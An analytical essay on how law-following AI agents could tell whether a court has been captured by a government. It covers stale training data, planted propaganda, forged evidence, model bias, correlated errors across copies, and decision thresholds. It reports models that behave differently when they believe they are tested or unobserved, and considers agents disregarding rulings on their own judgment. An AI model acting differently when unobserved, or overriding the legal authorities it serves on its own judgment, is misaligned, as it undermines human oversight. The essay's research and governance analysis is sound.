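O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways an AI agent could work out what the law requires, but leave open which it should use. An agent that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them. They find it more appealing, at least intuitively, for the agent to predict how a court would decide.

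Predicting a court's rulings is a poor way to determine the law once the court has been captured. The best forecast of its rulings is then whatever the government wants, so an agent that predicted them accurately would follow the government's wishes as if they were law.

O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss bribery. They don't want an agent to regard an act as legal because it could bribe or intimidate the judge. They compare the agent with American federal judges, who sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would rule on state law. They write that it would be improper to base that prediction on the knowledge that the swing justice takes bribes.

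The same principle could cover capture. The agent would predict how the court would rule if nobody controlled it. That helps only until the court rules. After that, the agent must either accept the ruling or replace it with its own idea of what an honest court would have decided. To choose sensibly, it has to know whether the court is captured, and none of the ten questions in the article's research agenda is about how it would know.

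*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, suggests that in a truly ambiguous constitutional crisis, military AI systems could either follow their best interpretation of the law or stay out and leave matters to human soldiers. Either way, the system first has to recognise that it is in such a crisis.

### What the workshop and the critics add

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at the University of Cambridge in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that legal questions are easier to resolve than moral ones, and again suggest that agents might judge legality by predicting what courts will do. Participants criticised the proposal on many grounds, including liability, mental states and the dangers of perfect enforcement, but the main text does not mention the possibility that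 a court has been captured.

One observation from the workshop is that judicial opinions often leave out part of the reasoning that produced them, which limits their value as data. In a captured court, the missing part may be a telephone call telling the judge how to rule, and a program trained on the opinions would learn only the written justification.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, mainly doubts that developers can make legal compliance last, since an agent might comply during testing and stop when oversight weakens. Hernandez Delgado also points out that laws can embody the biases of dominant groups, that legal regimes can conflict, and that following the spirit of a law rather than its letter requires moral judgment. The last objection applies strongly to captured courts. An agent that rejects a formally valid ruling because the court has lost its independence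 relies on a view of what courts are for, which is the kind of value judgment O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by choosing law.

Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark that would measure how well a system refuses unlawful requests and how often it wrongly refuses lawful ones. The benchmark would need a rule for captured courts. If it counted every court-approved request as lawful, an agent that refused the tax audits after the ruling would lose points.

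Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) says it isn't obvious what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of its scenarios, judges under pressure from a head of state let him fill the government with AI systems that put his orders first. To reduce the risk of coups, the report argues that autonomous military systems should refuse some orders even when a leader insists they are legal. It also predicts that people will be reluctant to trust AI with that judgment, and that leaders will use AI to write convincing legal justifications.

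### Developers' published rules

O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading AI companies already tell their agents to follow the law. Two companies' published rules differ in how they handle a court that approves an abuse.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help with illegitimate concentrations of power. Anthropic reasons that people who seize power have historically needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, and that a model should be able to refuse as those people could. The constitution judges legitimacy by whether somebody gained power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, and whether its holder acts openly. Anthropic also wants the model to support checks and balances even where the law doesn't require them, so Claude could refuse to help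 with the tax audits even after a captured court had approved them.

The same document advises caution about what a model should do on its own judgment. Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to, may be the target of deliberate deception, and runs in many copies that make the same mistakes. Anthropic therefore prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action. The document gives no method for finding out whether a particular court still works as a check.

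The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to take illegal actions and rule out using the company's models to erode participation in civic processes, but they don't settle whose reading of the law counts when a court's legitimacy is in dispute. A rule about illegitimate power can't work for courts unless the system can recognise a captured one. To do that, the system needs up-to-date facts, sources the captors don't control, a correct classification of the evidence, and some protection against forged documents and false claims.

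### Facts later than the training data

A language model learns from text that ends on some date. If its data ended in April 2021, it would have described El Salvador's Constitutional Chamber in May as a court that had defied the president, though the judges who had done so no longer sat there. At the rough base rate of 2% a year, a model still in use 18 months after its data ended has about a 3% chance of being out of date in this way about any given court, which amounts to two or three courts across some 90 democracies.

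Search tools can fill the gap, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to use them to track changes in the law. But an agent would have to check the court even when nothing in the task suggests a reason to, so developers would need to make that check routine.

The best evidence on how models rate institutions comes from attempts to reproduce V-Dem's expert scores. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) tested two models on more than 50 of V-Dem's questions for 171 countries in 2023. The models refused few questions, and their answers largely agreed with the experts' for many countries. V-Dem released the 2023 scores after both models were trained, so the models couldn't have memorised them. But they had probably read plenty of news from 2023, since their training data ran into the last months of that year. The experiment is therefore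 weak evidence of how well a model would rate events it has never read about.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats the exercise with newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, on 9,041 scores. Every model did worse on the scores that had changed since the previous year. For detecting capture, this weakness matters more than the models' high overall agreement with V-Dem. If 5% of scores changed in a year (an invented figure), a program that repeated last year's scores would be right 95% of the time and miss every change, including every capture. The newer models may also have seen the published scores during training, so some of their agreement with V-Dem could come from memorization.

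Both experiments tested recall and did not let the models read current documents. A model that read a new statute before answering might do much better, or it might give too much weight to the last thing it read.

### Sources the captors don't control

An agent that searches the web after a takeover will find the new court president's press releases on the court's website and the government's explanation in government newspapers, and often in foreign newspapers that quote them. Sources that criticise the takeover may be censored, harder to find, or in a language the search didn't cover.

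*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in training data, which contain too much English-language, recent and Western material. Models trained on such data tend towards the accepted view and probably present contested or poorly documented episodes as settled instead of flagging them. A takeover is usually contested at first, and in a small country it may also be poorly documented.

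People can also plant material for models to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by a pro-Kremlin network of websites and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Such sites can mislead an AI agent without persuading any human readers if the agent's search engine treats them as news.

The agent's best defence is to prefer documents that a captor has to publish, or whose publication would hurt the captor. A decree removing five judges has legal effect only if the government issues it, so the decree is good evidence even though it comes from the government. The government's statement that it removed them for corruption is much weaker evidence. An agent could apply this distinction mechanically, but it would still miss what a government leaves out, such as a judgment it refuses to publish.

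### Classifying the evidence

Even with good documents, the agent still has to tell reform from capture, which careful scholars find hard. Weidmann and colleagues found that when the models disagreed with the experts, each erred in a consistent direction, some rating countries' democratic quality too low and others too high. Combining the two kinds of model reduced the problem, but Weidmann and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to replace human coders because nobody knows in advance how far, or in which direction, a model's ratings will be off.

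If a ministry uses an AI agent, its choice of supplier could therefore decide whether it obeys a court. A developer could correct for the model's strictness, as V-Dem does for its experts', but the correction would be based on established cases and might not fit a new one.

A more specific worry is that a model's political leanings could bias its judgment of a court. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research finding that the political views models express are closest to the centre-left, and use it to argue for aligning AI with law instead of with values. But a model with such leanings might judge the same court reform more harshly when a right-wing government proposes it. The bias that aligning AI with law was meant to avoid would then affect the model's judgment about whose law counts.

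A model's answer may also depend on the language of the question. *Democratic or authoritarian?*, from Lara Translate, summarises an experiment on several models. In English, most models' answers clearly favoured democratic values and leaders. In Mandarin, the answers were less supportive of democracy and more favourable to authoritarian leaders. The experiment didn't cover courts, but it gives a reason to check whether a model would rate Poland's Tribunal the same way in Polish and in English.

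### Forged evidence and false claims

The person who tells an AI agent that a court is captured has often just lost a case there. That person may supply documents, and the agent can't call the court's registry to ask whether they are real.

The possibility of forgery limits how much any file can prove. If a fraction f of sound courts would face a forged file that the agent can't tell from a genuine one, the file's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/f. If f is 5%, the ratio is at most 20, so even the most damning file can raise the probability of capture from 2% to at most 29%. A second document from the same user adds almost nothing, because someone who forged the first could also have forged the second.

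Documents are harder to fake when the agent fetches them itself from several places, since a forger would have to control every place. Digital signatures on official gazettes help show that a document is genuine, but they can't help when the government itself is lying.

A government that controls its AI agents' instructions can also falsely tell them that a court order is a forgery or that a higher court has suspended it. Human officials hear such claims too, but they also read newspapers and talk to colleagues, while an AI agent may see only what its operator allows.

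### What forecasting results add

Forecasting tests measure how well models handle uncertainty about events after their training. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people for the probabilities of future events and scores them by average squared error, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually good predictions. Based on the trend at that time, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

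Models of this quality could help with one of the two estimates an observer needs, the chance that a government will control a court within a year. Forecasters can break that estimate into questions with clear answers, such as whether a bill will pass by July or whether a judge will leave office early. The other estimate is whether a court is captured today. No event on a fixed date settles that question, so forecasters get no feedback to learn from.

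A model can also score well on average while being overconfident where that does the most damage. For example, it might be right only 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 95%. If it rarely gave such answers, its average score could still be good, but those are the answers that would lead an agent to disregard a court.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

Nobody seems to have published a test of language models on court capture. The closest results concern democracy scores, forecasts and obvious lawbreaking. Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help with violating the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, but the violations were easy to recognise and no court had approved them.

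A proper test could use dated evidence files:

1. Researchers choose courts that governments captured, courts that survived an attack, such as Israel's in 2023, and courts that went through ordinary reforms.
2. For each court they prepare files for several dates, containing only documents that existed on that day, including the government's own reasons. For Poland the dates might be 20 November 2015, 12 March 2016, 22 December 2016 and 17 March 2017.
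3. The model reads one file and gives the probability that the court is captured and the probability that it will be within a year.
4. Researchers change one thing at a time. They translate the file, remove the independent press, swap the governing party's politics, add a forged judgment, or let the user insist that the court is a puppet.
5. They record misses, false alarms and delay, and how much each change moved the answer.

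Any recent model's training data will include how the Polish case ended, so the model could recognise the case and answer from memory. Researchers could change the names and details, or invent a country, and compare the results with those from the original files. A large gap would show that the model was relying on memory rather than judgement. Real cases from after the training date would be better, but about two captures a year occur among democracies, so collecting 25 would take more than a decade.

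The workshop report warns that published test questions can leak into the training data of later models, so the researchers would have to keep some files secret. It also warns that the right answers need to be reasonably objective, but scholars disagree about when Venezuela's courts were captured. Hernandez Delgado adds that in one study of 25 models, five were more willing to give harmful answers when they had reason to think they were in real use rather than being tested. Good results on the files might therefore not carry over to real use.

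### How sure the agent would have to be

Suppose wrongly disregarding a sound court does nine times as much harm as obeying a captured one. Weighing the two errors as before, the agent should disregard the court only if the odds of capture are better than 9 to 1, a probability above 90%.

Raising the probability of capture from 2% to 90% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 441, because the odds have to rise from 2:98 to 9:1. The table assumes, as before, that each sign appears in 80% of captures and 5% of other cases. The last column also assumes that the agent misreads one sign in ten, either overlooking it or seeing it where it isn't.

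| Independent signs the agent reports | Probability of capture if it reads every sign correctly | Probability if it misreads one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 99% | 75% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 94% |

If the agent misreads one sign in ten, the likelihood ratio of each sign falls from 16 to about 5, because the agent then sees more false signs than real ones in courts that haven't been captured. It needs four independent signs instead of three, and few takeovers produce four in their first months.

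It would also be hard to prove that an agent was good enough. To reach a likelihood ratio of 441 while recognising 90% of captures, it could raise a false alarm for only about 1 sound court in 500. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,500 sound courts without a single false alarm, since the upper limit on the true rate after n such cases is about 3/n. The task becomes manageable if the agent assesses only courts already under visible attack. If, say, a third of those were captured, a likelihood ratio of 18 would be enough, and about 60 courts that stayed independent could show it if none set off a false alarm.

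The figure of nine is only an illustration, and the right number depends on the act. If an agent wrongly ignores a court's decision on a parking fine, the harm is small and easy to repair. If a captured court has approved mass arrests, obeying it could be far worse than wrongly refusing. If a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops from 90% to 25%. A single threshold for all rulings would therefore be a mistake, but letting the agent set its own threshold for each case would add another judgment it could get wrong.

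### Copies of one model err together

Suppose a thousand offices must each decide whether to keep obeying a court, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If human officials decide separately, about 100 offices will be wrong, and the chance that more than 150 are wrong is less than one in a million. If a thousand copies of one model decide from the same documents, there is a 10% chance that nearly all of them are wrong at once. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but a sound court can survive disobedience by 100 offices and probably not by 1,000.

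Asking several copies doesn't help much either. Five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time will have a correct majority 94% of the time. Five copies of a model that is right 80% of the time will mostly give the same answer, so the majority will still be right only about 80% of the time. A forged file that deceives one copy will probably deceive the others.

Agreement between models from different developers is stronger evidence than agreement between copies of one model. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* treats agreement between independent models as a measurable sign of reliability, and uses disagreement to find contested cases that people should examine. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models' errors overlap, as the errors of V-Dem's experts may when they read the same newspaper or share a mood. Agreement between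 these models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent assessors would be.

### Who should decide

The AI could judge for itself whether a court has been captured. No other response is fast enough for a takeover like El Salvador's, and the military systems Forethought describes would need something like it. But the evidence that AI can do this is thin. Models do worst at judging changes, their leanings are unknown in advance, and no published test covers courts. Someone could also talk the AI into dismissing an independent court, and the company that trains it may have its own lawsuits before that court.

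People could make the decision instead, using evidence the agent gathers. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, suggest a similar arrangement for V-Dem. Its experts don't record the facts behind their scores, so models would collect background information with references, and the experts would check it. When a court's independence is in doubt, an agent could compile a similar file, linking each dismissal, statute and changed panel to its source. A person could then check the evidence in much less time than it would take to find it.

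It is hard to choose who should decide whether a court has been captured. In a government office, the responsible official may answer to the people who captured it. The developer could decide for all its models, but then a private company would be judging the legitimacy of the world's courts. O'Keefe and colleagues chose law over values as the standard for AI systems partly to avoid giving developers that kind of power. For government agents, an outside body with members from several parties would be better, although a government that can capture a court can often capture that body too.

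Developers or legislatures could also set triggers in advance, so that nobody has to make the judgment during a crisis. The table applies three possible triggers to recent cases and includes Israel's Supreme Court as a court that survived.

| Trigger | Poland | El Salvador | Mexico | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the highest court's judges change within a month | Never | May 2021 | September 2025 | Never |
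| Someone sits in a seat that the court itself has held wasn't vacant | Early 2017 | May 2021 | Never | Never |
| An international body warns about the court | March 2016, nine months before the takeover | May 2021 | September 2024, a year before | 2023, a false alarm |

Acting when either of the first two triggers occurs would have caught all three takeovers within weeks, with no false alarm in Israel. That result overstates how well the triggers work, because they were chosen with these cases in view, and a government that knew the rule could avoid setting them off by replacing judges over two months instead of one. Published triggers are still useful because a user can't argue an agent out of them, they apply to both political camps, and anybody can check whether they have occurred. Waiting for an international court to rule would be safer but very slow. The Court of Justice of the European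 Union ruled on the Polish Tribunal's independence only about nine years after the takeover.

Finally, the agent could pause when in doubt, declining to take any irreversible action. Suppose that obeying a captured court does 1 unit of harm, disregarding a sound one does 9, and pausing does 0.3 either way. Pausing is then the best choice whenever the probability of capture is between 30% and about 97%. Below that range the agent should obey the ruling, and above it the agent should disregard the ruling. An agent that read every sign correctly would therefore pause at the second strong sign and would need a third before disregarding the ruling.

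Pausing can favor one side. If a court orders a prisoner's release and the agent pauses, the prisoner stays in prison. An agent could instead be more suspicious of a doubtful court's rulings when they permit government action than when they forbid it, since a captured court rarely stops the government that controls it. This would have worked in El Salvador. It works badly in Poland today, because the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings against the present government may serve the party that chose its judges. People could also exploit pausing by raising doubts about every court whose rulings they disliked, so a user's claim alone shouldn't make an agent pause.

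The most defensible arrangement is probably for the agent to obey courts by default, check the published triggers itself, and pause irreversible acts when one of them occurs. It then gives the evidence to people outside the chain of command. The agent may raise the alarm based on its own estimate that a court has been captured, but may never disregard a court on that basis. This limits the damage if a model repeats the same error a thousand times. It offers no protection against a government that fills ordinary vacancies with loyal judges for five years, because no trigger occurs and the agents keep obeying the court, as most people do.
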